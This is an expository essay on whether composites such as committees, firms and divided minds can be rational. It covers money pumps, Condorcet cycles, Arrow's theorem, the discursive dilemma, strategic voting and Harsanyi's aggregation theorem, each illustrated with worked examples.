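# Can a whole made of goal-directed parts be rational? Groups, divided minds and composite AI systems

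## What it means for a group, or a mind made of parts, to be rational

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given preferences and beliefs ought to choose. Its textbook agent is a single person, but economists apply the same theory to firms and political scientists to states. Many of these larger agents have goal-directed parts. A firm has managers who want promotion and shareholders who want dividends, and a committee has voters. Some psychologists describe the human mind as a set of competing drives, and engineers now build AI systems in which several agents divide up one task.

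A *part*, or *member*, is a component with its own goals. A *composite* is a whole made of several parts that together produce its behaviour, either through a rule, such as a vote, or by interacting, as buyers and sellers do in a market. Whether a composite can be rational depends a good deal on what one takes rationality to require.

### Preferences that fit together

Decision theorists have worked out one requirement of rationality, *coherence*, in great detail. Choices or judgements are coherent when they fit together as one set of preferences and beliefs would require. Coherence doesn't limit what an agent may want, so a person who cares only about owning as much string as possible can be perfectly coherent. Four conditions of coherence matter most.

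*Completeness* holds when, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or regards the two as exactly equally good, which rules out finding them incomparable. Whether rationality requires this is contested. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers think that rationality constrains only the judgements an agent actually holds, and most decision theorists require only that the agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without violating the other conditions.

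*Transitivity* means that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An agent violates transitivity if it has a *preference cycle*, in which it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

*Independence* requires that if an agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble containing A to the same gamble with B in A's place. Someone who prefers a week in Rome to a week in Oslo should prefer a coin toss between Rome and staying home to a coin toss between Oslo and staying home.

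*Time consistency* means that the plan an agent judges best today is still the one it judges best when the time comes to carry it out. A smoker violates it if they decide on Sunday to quit on Monday, then on Monday put it off to Tuesday without having learned anything new.

An agent can meet all four by working from a single scale of value. A *utility* is a number that measures how far an agent prefers an outcome to the alternatives, and the *expected utility* of an act, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines it, is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A gamble with an even chance of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5, so an agent who could have 6 for certain should decline it. An *expected utility maximiser* always picks the option with the highest such number on one fixed scale. Since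 numbers cannot run in circles, neither can its preferences. (Whether coherence in turn requires a utility function is disputed, and markets are the usual test case.)

The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the *money pump*, in which an agent finds each trade in a series acceptable but ends up with less than it began with. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces the argument to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. In their example, Mr. S. is choosing among three academic posts: full professor at $5,000 a year, associate professor at $5,500, and assistant professor at $6,000. A step up in rank matters more to him than $500, so he prefers full professor to associate and associate to assistant. But $1,000 matters more to him than rank, so he prefers assistant to full.

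Suppose Mr. S. is a full professor and the dean charges $1 for each change of contract. He pays $1 to become an assistant professor, another to move from assistant to associate, and a third to move from associate back to full, because he prefers each new post to the one he leaves. He is then back in his original post and $3 poorer, and the dean can start again. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) charges only for the last trade, which is enough to leave the agent worse off.

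The argument has gaps. Mr. S. might see where the trades are leading and refuse the first one. Dougherty calls this the foresight response in *A Deluxe Money Pump* and tries to block it with a modified series of trades. The argument also requires a price so small that Mr. S. prefers the new post even after paying, but *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, a forum post, points out that arbitrarily small payments need not exist. Still, even a careful Mr. S. who never meets a dean has a problem, because whichever post he holds, he would rather have another.

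Mr. S. can also be described as a small composite of two wishes, one for standing and one for money. Ranking the three posts by standing gives one order, and ranking them by pay gives the reverse. Neither order contains a cycle. The cycle comes from his rule for choosing between them, which is to go by standing when the pay gap is small and by pay when it is large.

### Coherent, useful to its parts, or an agent at all

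Three questions about a composite are separate: whether it is an agent, whether its choices are coherent, and whether those choices serve its parts' goals. A household in which one parent decides everything may make completely consistent choices that leave everyone else miserable. Motorway traffic gets most drivers where they are going, but it has no preferences that could be coherent or incoherent.

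In the *prisoner's dilemma*, the parts do badly even though nothing else is wrong. The original story involves two prisoners deciding whether to confess, but the name covers any situation with the same pattern of payoffs. Suppose Ana and Bea fish the same lake. Each can hold back or overfish, and neither can see what the other does until the season is over. The first number in each cell is Ana's utility and the second is Bea's.

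| | Bea holds back | Bea overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ana overfishes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bea holds back, Ana gets 4 by overfishing and 3 by holding back. If Bea overfishes, Ana gets 1 by overfishing and 0 by holding back. So overfishing is better for Ana whatever Bea does, and the same is true for Bea. Both overfish and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. This is a *Pareto failure* (after the economist Vilfredo Pareto), an outcome that is worse for every part than another possible outcome.

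The numbers are utilities, so they already include whatever concern Ana and Bea have for each other, and a pair who cared more would be playing a different game. Neither of them chose incoherently, since they can each fully satisfy all four conditions. The pair has no preferences of its own and made no decision, so there is no need to imagine a group agent that decided badly.

A fine can solve this problem. With a fine of 2 for overfishing, Ana gets 2 instead of 4 from overfishing when Bea holds back, and −1 instead of 1 when Bea overfishes too, so holding back is now better for Ana in both cases. Both fishers then avoid the fine, but someone still has to pay a warden to watch the lake. Economists call the version of this problem with many fishers the tragedy of the commons.

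### The independence thesis

The fishers illustrate half of what Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011), in *The Independence Thesis*, call by that name. The thesis is that rational individuals can form irrational groups and that rational groups can consist of irrational individuals. If both statements are true, good advice for a person working alone may be bad advice for a community, and vice versa. Economists have plenty of examples of the first statement, but the second is more surprising.

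Mayo-Wilson and colleagues test both in a mathematical model of a research community. In one version, doctors try out treatments for a disease, each with a fixed but unknown chance of success. In every round, each doctor treats a patient and sees the result, along with the results of the doctors she shares data with. A *method* is her rule for choosing the next treatment based on those results. The standard of rationality is eventual success, meaning that the probability that she picks a best treatment approaches one as the trials go on.

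Suppose a doctor gives her *n*th patient the treatment with the best record so far with probability *n*/(*n*+1), and a random treatment with probability 1/(*n*+1). Her experiments become rarer but never stop, because the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. Working alone, she will in the long run settle on a best treatment. If she instead always used the treatment with the best record, an unlucky start could make her abandon the best treatment for good.

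The doctor could instead experiment less when she has more evidence from others. She tries a random treatment at a rate of 1/*n*ᵏ, where *k* is the number of trials she has seen divided by the number she has run herself. When she works alone, *k* is 1 and she still succeeds. With one colleague, *k* is 2, and the number of random trials she can expect to run in her whole career is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64. Two such doctors will on average run about three between them, and both may get stuck on an inferior treatment. A method that is rational for a doctor working alone can therefore fail when two doctors use it together. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues liken the result to groupthink.

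The reverse case involves stubborn doctors, each of whom gives her favourite treatment with probability 1/*n* and otherwise uses whichever has the best record. Any of them alone can get stuck on an inferior treatment, but the whole network succeeds if every treatment is some doctor's favourite. The doctor who favours the best treatment keeps trying it, her neighbours see the results and adopt it, and their neighbours learn from them.

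These results hold when a group shares data only among its own members. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also consider a stricter standard, *universal convergence*, under which a method must lead to a best treatment in any network, even among colleagues who prescribe bad treatments forever. Under this standard the first half of the thesis is false, because individuals who meet it always form a group that meets the corresponding group standard. The second half still holds, and the stubborn champions are again the example. So whether the thesis is true, and in particular whether rational individuals can form irrational groups, depends on the criterion of rationality.

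The model has a fixed network and treatments whose success rates never change. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues answer that any richer model could still represent the same methods, so the divergence would reappear in it. That seems right about what is possible, but it leaves open how often the divergence occurs in real communities. A community that succeeds in the limit may also treat a great many patients badly along the way.

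Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) observe in *Cartesian Frames* that the group in this model has no actions of its own and counts as rational when all its members succeed. The theorems are therefore about whether a composite serves its parts. They propose a formalism that combines the acts available to several agents into those of one larger agent, so that a single standard, such as maximising expected utility, can apply to both the members and the whole.

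### When a collection counts as an agent

The most discussed account of group agents is in *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) restates their conditions for agency. An agent has states that represent how things are (its beliefs), states that represent how it would like things to be (its goals), and a capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals in light of those beliefs. These conditions don't require a brain, and List thinks that firms, courts, states and robots can meet them.

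Many collections of people do not qualify as agents. The pedestrians in a street at a given moment don't, and List holds that striking workers don't either, even though they act together and may share an intention. Pettit, in *Five elements of group agency* (2023), explains why with the example of strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act jointly, but they are organised only for this one plan, so nothing settles what the group would have done if there had been a life raft on the sand, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff instead. A company or a church, by contrast, has standing procedures for pursuing its purposes when circumstances change. Pettit adds that the members must knowingly go along with the arrangement, though perhaps only because they need the wages, and that the group needs an authorised voice, which can be a spokesperson or a procedure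 that settles what it seeks and thinks. The group can then make commitments and keep them, even if its members disagree bitterly.

List draws on the social sciences to argue that groups can literally be agents. Economists explain what firms do, and scholars of international relations explain what states do, by ascribing goals and beliefs to them. List argues that if an explanation requires a property, we have a provisional reason to think that property is real. List and Pettit add that a group's attitudes can differ from its members', since majority votes on connected questions may contradict each other even when each voter's views are consistent.

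Some philosophers hold that being rational is a matter of responding correctly to one's reasons, such as the evidence, and that coherence follows as a by-product. This is fairly plausible for one person, but a group's verdicts can clash even when each member weighs the evidence on each question carefully. Lara Buchak and Philip Pettit argued in 2015 that such problems count against a theory of group rationality based on reasons alone, because a group has to attend to coherence separately. *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality* defends the opposite view, that what a group ought to believe depends on the evidence the group has and need not be a function of what its members believe. This avoids the clash in theory, but a real committee still needs some way of getting from its members' opinions to a verdict.

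Sceptics think that talk of group minds is only a manner of speaking. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, accepts that a group may have to adopt judgements that none of its members hold, but denies that the group therefore controls those judgements. Individuals decide which questions go on the agenda, and they can vote against their real opinions to get the result they want. On this view, it is a useful fiction that a firm is an agent, like a figure of speech or a simplifying assumption in a model. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, compares group agents to the laws of thermodynamics, which are more compact than a statistical description of every particle but reduce to it entirely. Spiegel argues that being able to describe something more briefly is no evidence that an additional thing exists.

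The dispute matters less for judging coherence than one might expect. A board that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is vulnerable to the dean's three trades whether or not it has a mind. Moen's point about strategy matters more in practice, because it affects what an observer can infer from a group's verdicts. If members misreport their opinions, a procedure can produce consistent verdicts that are false and that hardly any member believes.

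## A committee that votes: circular preferences and contradictory verdicts

A board can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when every member's ranking is transitive. The French mathematician Condorcet published this result in 1785, and scholars then largely forgot it for a century and a half. When the economist Duncan Black began to study committees in the 1940s, he was surprised to learn that only Condorcet and the Oxford logician Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) had already worked out some of the elementary logic (Public Choice Society, 2024).

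### Condorcet's cycle and the power of the chair

Suppose a council committee of three has to decide what to build on an empty plot.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ines** | Park | Housing | Market |
| **Jonas** | Housing | Market | Park |
| **Kofi** | Market | Park | Housing |

The committee votes on two options at a time. The park beats housing 2–1 with the votes of Ines and Kofi, housing beats the market 2–1 with the votes of Ines and Jonas, and the market beats the park 2–1 with the votes of Jonas and Kofi. Whichever option the committee picks, two of its three members prefer the same alternative to it.

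A chair who controls the order of the votes can therefore get any result. To get the park, the chair puts housing against the market first. Housing wins, and then loses to the park. A chair who wants housing opens with the park against the market, and one who wants the market opens with the park against housing.

The members might anticipate this. If the park comes up last, Jonas, who ranks it third, can work out that it would beat housing. He does better to vote for the market in the first round, even though he prefers housing, because the market would then beat the park. But a chair who expects the members to vote this way can still choose the outcome by changing the agenda, since each of the three options wins under one of the three possible orders.

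With a fourth option, the chair can even get the committee to choose a plan that every member ranks below another. The fourth plan here is to open the same market a year late, which every member ranks just below opening it on time. The chair first puts the on-time market against housing, and housing wins. Housing then loses to the park, and the park loses to the delayed market, which Jonas and Kofi both prefer to it. A majority approves each step, but the result is a Pareto failure because all three members would rather have the market on time.

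The dean's three trades would also work on the committee, though not on Ines, Jonas or Kofi alone. Suppose the committee has chosen the park, and an architect charges it €100 for each change of plan. Jonas and Kofi vote to pay for a switch to the market, then Ines and Jonas for a switch to housing, and finally Ines and Kofi for a switch back to the park. Each member has voted for two of the three changes, and the committee has its original plan and €300 less.

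### Arrow's theorem

Voting on pairs is only one aggregation rule, and another might do better. Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student in economics, approached the problem by listing what a good rule should do and asking which rules qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of members' rankings.
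- *Social ordering*: the rule always produces a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every member prefers one option to another, so does the composite.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no member whose preferences the composite always follows, whatever the others want.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how the composite ranks two options depends only on how the members rank those two. (Despite the name, this is a different condition from independence for gambles.)

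Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all five. Majority voting on pairs fails only social ordering.

A group is *decisive* over a pair of options if the composite prefers x to y whenever everyone in the group does. The University of Athens' *Elegant proof of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* presents the economist Amartya Sen's version of a proof based on decisive groups. It begins by showing that a group decisive over one pair is decisive over all pairs.

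Suppose a group can make the composite rank x above y even when everyone outside the group prefers y to x. Let the group rank these and two more options, a and b, in the order a, x, y, b. Let everyone outside rank a above x, and y above both x and b, with a and b in either order. Everyone prefers a to x and y to b, so by weak Pareto the composite does too. The group makes the composite rank x above y, so by transitivity the composite ranks a above b. By independence, this result can depend only on how everyone ranks a and b, and the outsiders could have ranked those two in either order. The group is therefore decisive over a and b as well. Similar steps cover the pairs that include x or y.

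Next, any decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group. Suppose we divide the group into two teams, Red and Blue. Red ranks the options x, y, z, Blue ranks them y, z, x, and everyone else ranks them z, x, y, which is Condorcet's pattern again. Both teams prefer y to z, so the composite does too. If the composite also prefers x to z, it agrees with Red and no one else. If it doesn't, it ranks z at least as high as x, and since it ranks y above z, it must rank y above x, which agrees with Blue and no one else. Either way, one team is decisive over a pair by itself, and so over every pair. UC San Diego's *Lecture Notes, May 23, 2011* (2011) call this the group contraction lemma.

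By weak Pareto, the whole committee is decisive. If we repeatedly divide it and keep the decisive team each time, we are eventually left with a single member, who is a dictator.

Condorcet's pattern reappears because Arrow's theorem is formally a generalisation of his paradox. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) reports that D'Antoni proved this for the case where members have no ties in their rankings, and that Livson and Prokopenko extended the proof to the full theorem.

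### What each way out costs

A committee can avoid the theorem's result by giving up any one of the conditions, but some of the rules this allows are useless. A dictator's ranking is transitive, and so is a rule that always ranks the options alphabetically, which violates only weak Pareto.

Black found a much better way to avoid cycles, which is to restrict the preferences that voters can have. Suppose the committee has chosen the park and is voting on how much to spend. Ines thinks €2 million is ideal, Jonas €5 million and Kofi €9 million, and each likes a figure less the further it lies above or below their ideal. Such preferences are *single-peaked*. Jonas and Ines prefer €5 million to any higher figure, and Jonas and Kofi prefer it to any lower one, so it beats every alternative. Black proved that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, majority voting always gives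 a transitive ranking, with the middle voter's ideal at the top.

Preferences in the original vote about the plot could not have been single-peaked. When three options lie along a line and preferences are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle option last, but each of the three building plans is somebody's last choice. A committee cannot decide to have single-peaked preferences, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from List and colleagues that deliberation sometimes moves people closer to them.

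Another option is to weaken transitivity by requiring it of the committee's strict preferences but not of ties. This blocks the contraction step in the proof, which went from "y is better than z" and "z is at least as good as x" to "y is better than x". But Piggins (2017), in *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems*, shows that power still spreads, which leads to the philosopher Allan Gibbard's result that the only rules left are oligarchies. In an oligarchy, a certain group gets its way when it is unanimous, and each of its members can veto any preference that goes against their own.

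Suppose Jonas and Kofi are the oligarchs. Both prefer the market to the park, so the committee does too. They disagree about housing, so the committee treats it as tied with the market and with the park. These ties cannot mean that the options are exactly equally good, and some theorists would call them gaps in the committee's preferences. If Ines becomes an oligarch too, the committee has no strict preference between any two of the three plans.

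A committee can also drop independence of irrelevant alternatives. The *Borda count* gives each option points according to its place in each member's ranking. Each of the three plans for the plot has one first, one second and one third place, so they tie and the cycle disappears. But members can use the other options to manipulate the result. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one voter ranks four candidates A, B, C, D and two voters rank them B, A, C, D. With four points for first place and one for last, B beats A by 11 to 10. If the first voter pretends to rank B last, B drops to 9 and A wins. Borda is said to have replied to this objection that he intended his scheme for honest people.

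Finally, members could report how strongly they feel. Suppose they score each plan from 0 to 10:

| | Park | Housing | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ines** | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| **Jonas** | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| **Kofi** | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| **Total** | 15 | 23 | 16 |

A ranking by total score cannot be circular, and housing has the highest total. But if one of Kofi's points represents three times as much utility as one of Ines's or Jonas's, his scores should count triple, and the market wins with 36 to housing's 31. Sen showed that numerical utilities do not avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless they can also be compared between people. Arrow thought such comparisons were meaningless, so his framework uses only rankings.

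Grades such as "good" and "poor" require less. Ranking options by their median grade satisfies all five conditions, restated for grades. Members must still mean roughly the same thing by "good", or a closely related impossibility result applies. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem had left out the possibility of grading.

### Three judges and a contract

Committees also reach verdicts, and these can contradict each other even when no preferences are involved. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, use a case from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

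| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1** | Yes | No | No |
| **Judge 2** | No | Yes | No |
| **Judge 3** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but majorities find that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. This can happen because a different majority accepts each premise, and only Judge 3 belongs to both. Lawyers call the problem the doctrinal paradox, and List and Pettit call the general version the *discursive dilemma*.

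They prove that any other rule has the same problem if it accepts any rational set of judgements from each member (universal domain), treats all members alike (anonymity) and treats all propositions alike (systematicity). When a group must judge at least two separate propositions and their conjunction, no such rule can always deliver judgements that are complete, consistent and closed under logical implication.

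The table is enough to prove this for three judges. "There was a contract", "there was a breach" and "the defendant is not liable" each have exactly two supporters. Under anonymity and systematicity, the court must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to hold the defendant liable. That implies that there was a contract, which the court has rejected.

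Courts and committees usually give up systematicity. Under *premise-based* voting, the judges vote on the contract and the breach, and the verdict that follows logically from those votes is "liable". Under *conclusion-based* voting, they vote only on liability and find the defendant not liable.

Premise-based voting gives the group reasons for its decision, but it may produce a decision that no member supports. List and Pettit describe three employees who own their company and are considering whether to forgo a pay rise and spend the money on a safety device. They agree to do so only if three premises hold: the danger is serious, the device is effective and the sacrifice is bearable. Each employee doubts a different premise, so each wants to keep the pay rise. Yet every premise has a 2–1 majority, so premise-based voting imposes a sacrifice that all three reject. Conclusion-based voting avoids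 this, but then the group cannot say which premise failed.

The members may also disagree about which questions are the premises, which lets the chair influence the result by choosing the order of the votes. If the court votes first on the contract and then on liability, and treats both results as binding, it must conclude that there was no breach, although two of its judges think there was. List and Pettit point out that any group with a record of past decisions faces this problem over time. A party that votes for lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June may find that those votes have already settled a question about other spending that comes up in September.

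Two other ways to avoid contradictory verdicts resemble ways around Arrow's theorem. If the members can be lined up so that on every question those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no, the middle member is always in the majority, and the group adopts that member's consistent views. Alternatively, a group facing *k* questions can accept an answer only if more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members support it. Fewer than one in *k* members then dissent from each accepted answer, so at least one member agrees with all of the accepted answers, which must therefore be consistent. With three questions and three judges, this rule requires unanimity, and the court in the example could not decide anything.

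### Members who misreport their judgements

All of this assumes that members vote as they believe. Judge 1 thinks there was a contract but no breach. Under premise-based voting, she can see that the court will hold the defendant liable, which she thinks is wrong. If she votes that there was no contract, the court rejects that premise 2–1 and finds the defendant not liable. The court's findings are then consistent, but it has declared that there was no contract when two of its three judges believe there was.

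In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen bases an objection to group agents on cases like this. In his example, all three members of a political party believe that greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them do not want the party to support policies to reduce emissions, so they vote against the climate claim to prevent that support. The party ends up denying something that all its members believe. His example is weaker than the judge's case, because the two members also reject the premise that warming would call for such policies, and their honest votes on that premise would have been enough to prevent the party's support. Moen answers that a false vote is an easy safeguard in case the others change their minds. He concludes that treating the party as an agent does not help to predict what it will do, since an agent's beliefs should respond to the evidence.

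List and Pettit have several replies, which Moen reports and disputes. One is to design the rule so that nobody gains by misreporting. Members with fixed concerns have no reason to lie if the group decides each proposition separately and extra support can never turn a yes into a no. But the contradictory verdict arose because the group decided connected propositions separately. For such propositions, only rules like dictatorship are both consistent and safe from misreporting.

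Another reply is to make members care more about the group getting its reasons right than about getting a particular outcome. List and Pettit suggest that the desire for others' esteem could help, though they concede that it is hard to see how to bring about such a change. Moen objects that a theory of real groups should not depend on members who never act strategically. If members care only about the outcome, conclusion-based voting removes their incentive to vote strategically, but the group then has no stated reasons that could be true or false.

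If Moen's argument is right, premise-based verdicts are still coherent, but their coherence is weak evidence that they are true. The argument does not show that misreporting is common.

### Does a group need to be transitive?

The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had taken a property of individual choice and demanded it of groups. In a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (online at Econlib as *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*), Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treat the individual participant as the only real decision-maker. They associate the opposing view, that collective choices should serve a goal of the group itself, with an organic conception of society. If the committee is just three people with a voting procedure, its cycle is no more irrational than Ines and Kofi's disagreement.

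Arrow answered in 1963 that transitivity matters because it makes a group's choice independent of the path it takes. Charles Plott later made this precise. If a group divides the options into smaller sets, chooses from each, and then chooses among the winners, the result should not depend on how it divided them. But Plott found that transitive strict preferences are enough for this, even if ties are not transitive. So Arrow's argument supports only this weaker condition, which by Gibbard's theorem still leads to oligarchy.

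All three members would rather have kept the €300 they spent on the architect's fees. Buchanan could accept this as an argument for transitivity, since it rests only on the members' own goals. It shows that transitivity is useful to them, but not that the group has a duty to be transitive, and other remedies might serve them equally well. A standing order against reopening a decision for five years would stop the fees even though the group's preferences would still be circular, but the chair would still control the first decision.

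Cycles may even protect minorities from the tyranny of the majority, according to an argument by Nicholas Miller that Barbaro and Kurella (2025) note in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*. If every winning coalition can lose to another, today's losers have a reason to keep taking part. Buchanan's challenge is much less convincing for a court. A defendant who is told that there was a contract, that they breached it and that they are not liable has good reason to complain, whether or not the court has a mind.

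### How often cycles occur

Barbaro and Kurella looked for cycles in 253 national elections in 59 countries. They used surveys in which over 420,000 voters rated parties or presidential candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned the ratings into rankings and compared every pair of parties or candidates. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle at the top. Of the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 did, and that cycle disappeared once they corrected for under-represented groups of voters. Among all 8,099 possible sets of three parties or candidates, they found five cycles.

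Their explanation is an approximate version of Black's, in which enough voters, but not necessarily all, have single-peaked preferences. Voters tend to give lower ratings to parties further from them on the left–right scale, so relatively few rank the middle party of any three last. In the 2017 Dutch election, about 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences over the three leading contenders in pairwise votes.

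Actual ranked ballots give similar results. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) looked for a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other in a pairwise vote. They found that 2 of 538 American elections, 14 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and none of 328 Australian elections lacked one. In one of the two American cases, a 2021 Minneapolis council race, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73 votes, Worlobah beat Arab by 15 and Arab beat Gordon by 225. Three standard methods of resolving cycles would elect Worlobah, and the method Todd and Volić propose would elect Arab, so the winner depends on the counting rule.

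Many reported cycles are also doubtful. The political scientist William Riker argued that manipulation of unstable majorities helped cause the American Civil War. In *Democracy Defended*, Gerry Mackie re-examined this and the other serious examples and, according to its publisher, Cambridge University Press, concluded that almost every one was mistaken.

Results differ for smaller groups and less political questions. Todd and Volić found no Condorcet winner in 26% of about 22,000 online polls, though some of those 26% were ties. Most of the polls were small. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* reports a study by Andrew Myers, who runs the polling site. In that study, 83% of non-political polls with at least 10 votes had a Condorcet winner, as did 98.8% of those with at least 300. In the varied collection of rankings in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*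 (2022), 86% had a Condorcet winner and another 8% had an option that at least never lost. The remaining 6% must contain cycles, and for rankings of cities that share was 35%.

A real committee's minutes may not show a cycle. When the chair put housing against the market and then against the park, the committee never voted between the park and the market, so the record shows two ordinary majorities. Some kinds of decision always produce cycles. Suppose Ines, Jonas and Kofi must divide €90,000 among their districts, and each wants as much as possible for their own. Any division gives at least one district some money, and the other two districts' members can always outvote that district's member and share that money between them.

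## Business partners under uncertainty: averaging different beliefs and values

A committee that adds up its members' scores never has circular preferences. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that adding is the only rational option for a composite facing risky choices. His argument works when the members agree about how likely things are. When they disagree, a composite can't both have coherent preferences and always respect its members' unanimous preferences, unless it obeys only one of them.

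Suppose Alice and Bob own a bakery. Both are expected utility maximisers, and they would like the firm to be one too.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The firm should also respect what the partners agree on. At a minimum, if Alice and Bob are each indifferent between two options, the firm should be too. Harsanyi proved that the firm's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs, plus perhaps a constant.

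Since the firm is indifferent whenever both partners are, the value it puts on an option can depend only on Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. Suppose one option is worth 8 to Alice and 2 to Bob, and another is worth 4 to Alice and 6 to Bob. A coin toss between them is worth 6 to Alice and 4 to Bob. The firm also maximises expected utility, so it must value the toss halfway between its values for the two options. The same reasoning applies to any other pair of options and any other odds, and only a weighted sum of the partners' expected utilities meets this requirement. If the firm must also side with a partner who has a preference when the other is indifferent, both weights are positive.

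The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. To choose them, the partners must make the comparisons between people that Arrow thought meaningless. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that even a composite that slightly violates the Pareto condition has a utility function close to a weighted sum.

Harsanyi's proof also needs everyone to agree on the odds. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) point out in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that his framework lets people differ in what they want but not in what they believe.

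### The last cake and the coin toss

Maximizing a weighted sum of utilities can leave one partner with nothing, even when the partners share the same beliefs. Suppose one cake is left at closing time, and each partner's utility is the share of it they take home. If Alice's weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4, every slice that moves from Bob to Alice raises the total, so Alice gets the whole cake. With equal weights, the firm is indifferent between all divisions, so a one-cent saving on the box could decide who gets everything.

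This result depends on the second half of the cake being worth as much as the first. Suppose instead that half a cake is worth 20 to each partner and a whole one 30. An equal split then totals 40, while giving the whole cake to one partner totals 30. If the partners' weights add up to one, the firm splits the cake whenever Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds.

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi that when something can't be split, tossing a coin for it is fairer than just handing it to someone. Mark Machina later illustrated the point with a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either. An expected utility maximiser cannot have these preferences, because the value of the toss is the average of two equal numbers. They also violate independence,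 which implies that if the two outcomes are equally good, replacing Abigail with Benjamin in the toss should make no difference. But a toss between Benjamin and Benjamin is the same as giving Benjamin the treat, and the mother prefers the original toss to that.

Suppose the coin lands and Abigail wins. Benjamin argues that their mother should toss again, because she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat. He can repeat this argument every time he loses. Machina answers that she can refuse, because Benjamin has had his chance. She then sticks to her plan and nobody can exploit her, but her preferences depend on risks that are already over.

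Defenders of independence reply that Machina's description of the outcomes is incomplete. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail just gets the treat" are different outcomes, and the mother prefers the first. Her toss is then a gamble between two fair outcomes, and preferring it to an unfair outcome doesn't violate independence. But redescribing outcomes can excuse almost any preferences. Mr. S. could remove the cycle in his preferences among three academic posts by insisting that being a full professor is a different job depending on which post he has just left. The philosopher John Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This seems to get both cases right, but it requires a view about what it is rational to want, and coherence requirements were supposed to make such a view unnecessary.

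If the children care only about the treat, redescribing the outcomes also fails to make the mother's preferences fit Harsanyi's theorem. Neither child minds whether Abigail got the treat by a toss or as a gift, but the mother does, so she violates the Pareto condition. If the children resent unfair treatment, their utilities already include the unfairness, and a weighted sum can count it. Alice and Bob can therefore have a firm that maximises expected utility and treats them fairly, provided they care about fairness.

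### A bet that both partners want

Now suppose the partners disagree about the facts. The council is deciding whether to put a tram stop outside the bakery. Alice thinks the probability of approval is 0.8, and Bob thinks it is 0.2. They consider a bet in which Bob pays Alice €10,000 if the council approves the stop, and Alice pays Bob €10,000 if it doesn't. A lawyer will charge each of them €1,000 to draw up the bet. Each partner's utility is their own money, in thousands of euros.

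Alice expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 5. Bob's probabilities are reversed, so he also expects 5. But if the firm adds their utilities with equal weights, one partner's gain cancels the other's loss, leaving only the lawyer's fees of 1 each. The firm therefore expects −2, whatever probability it gives to the tram stop, and rejects a bet that both partners want.

Unequal weights can make the firm accept, but then it has to ignore one partner's belief, which is worse. Suppose the firm values Alice's money more than Bob's and no lawyer is involved. The partners would also agree to a bet in which Alice wins 10 from Bob if the stop is approved and Bob wins 39 from her if it isn't, because Alice expects to gain 0.2 and Bob 29.2. The firm can agree only if its probability for the stop is above 39/49, or about 0.796. Now suppose a terrace would earn each partner 10 if the stop is approved and cost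 each of them 41 if it isn't. Both are against it, so the firm must be too, which requires a probability below 41/51, or about 0.804. Examples with stakes closer to 40 force the firm's probability to be exactly 0.8, which is Alice's probability, whatever Bob believes.

Bob's interests also lose their weight. Suppose a deal gives Alice 1 for certain, while Bob wins 100 if the council rejects the stop and loses 100 if it approves. Bob expects to gain 60, so both partners want the deal. The firm, using Alice's probability, expects Bob to lose 60, so it can agree only if it gives Alice's interests more than 60 times the weight of Bob's. Higher stakes push this ratio up without limit, which makes Alice a dictator. If the firm had favoured Bob's money at the start, he would be the dictator instead.

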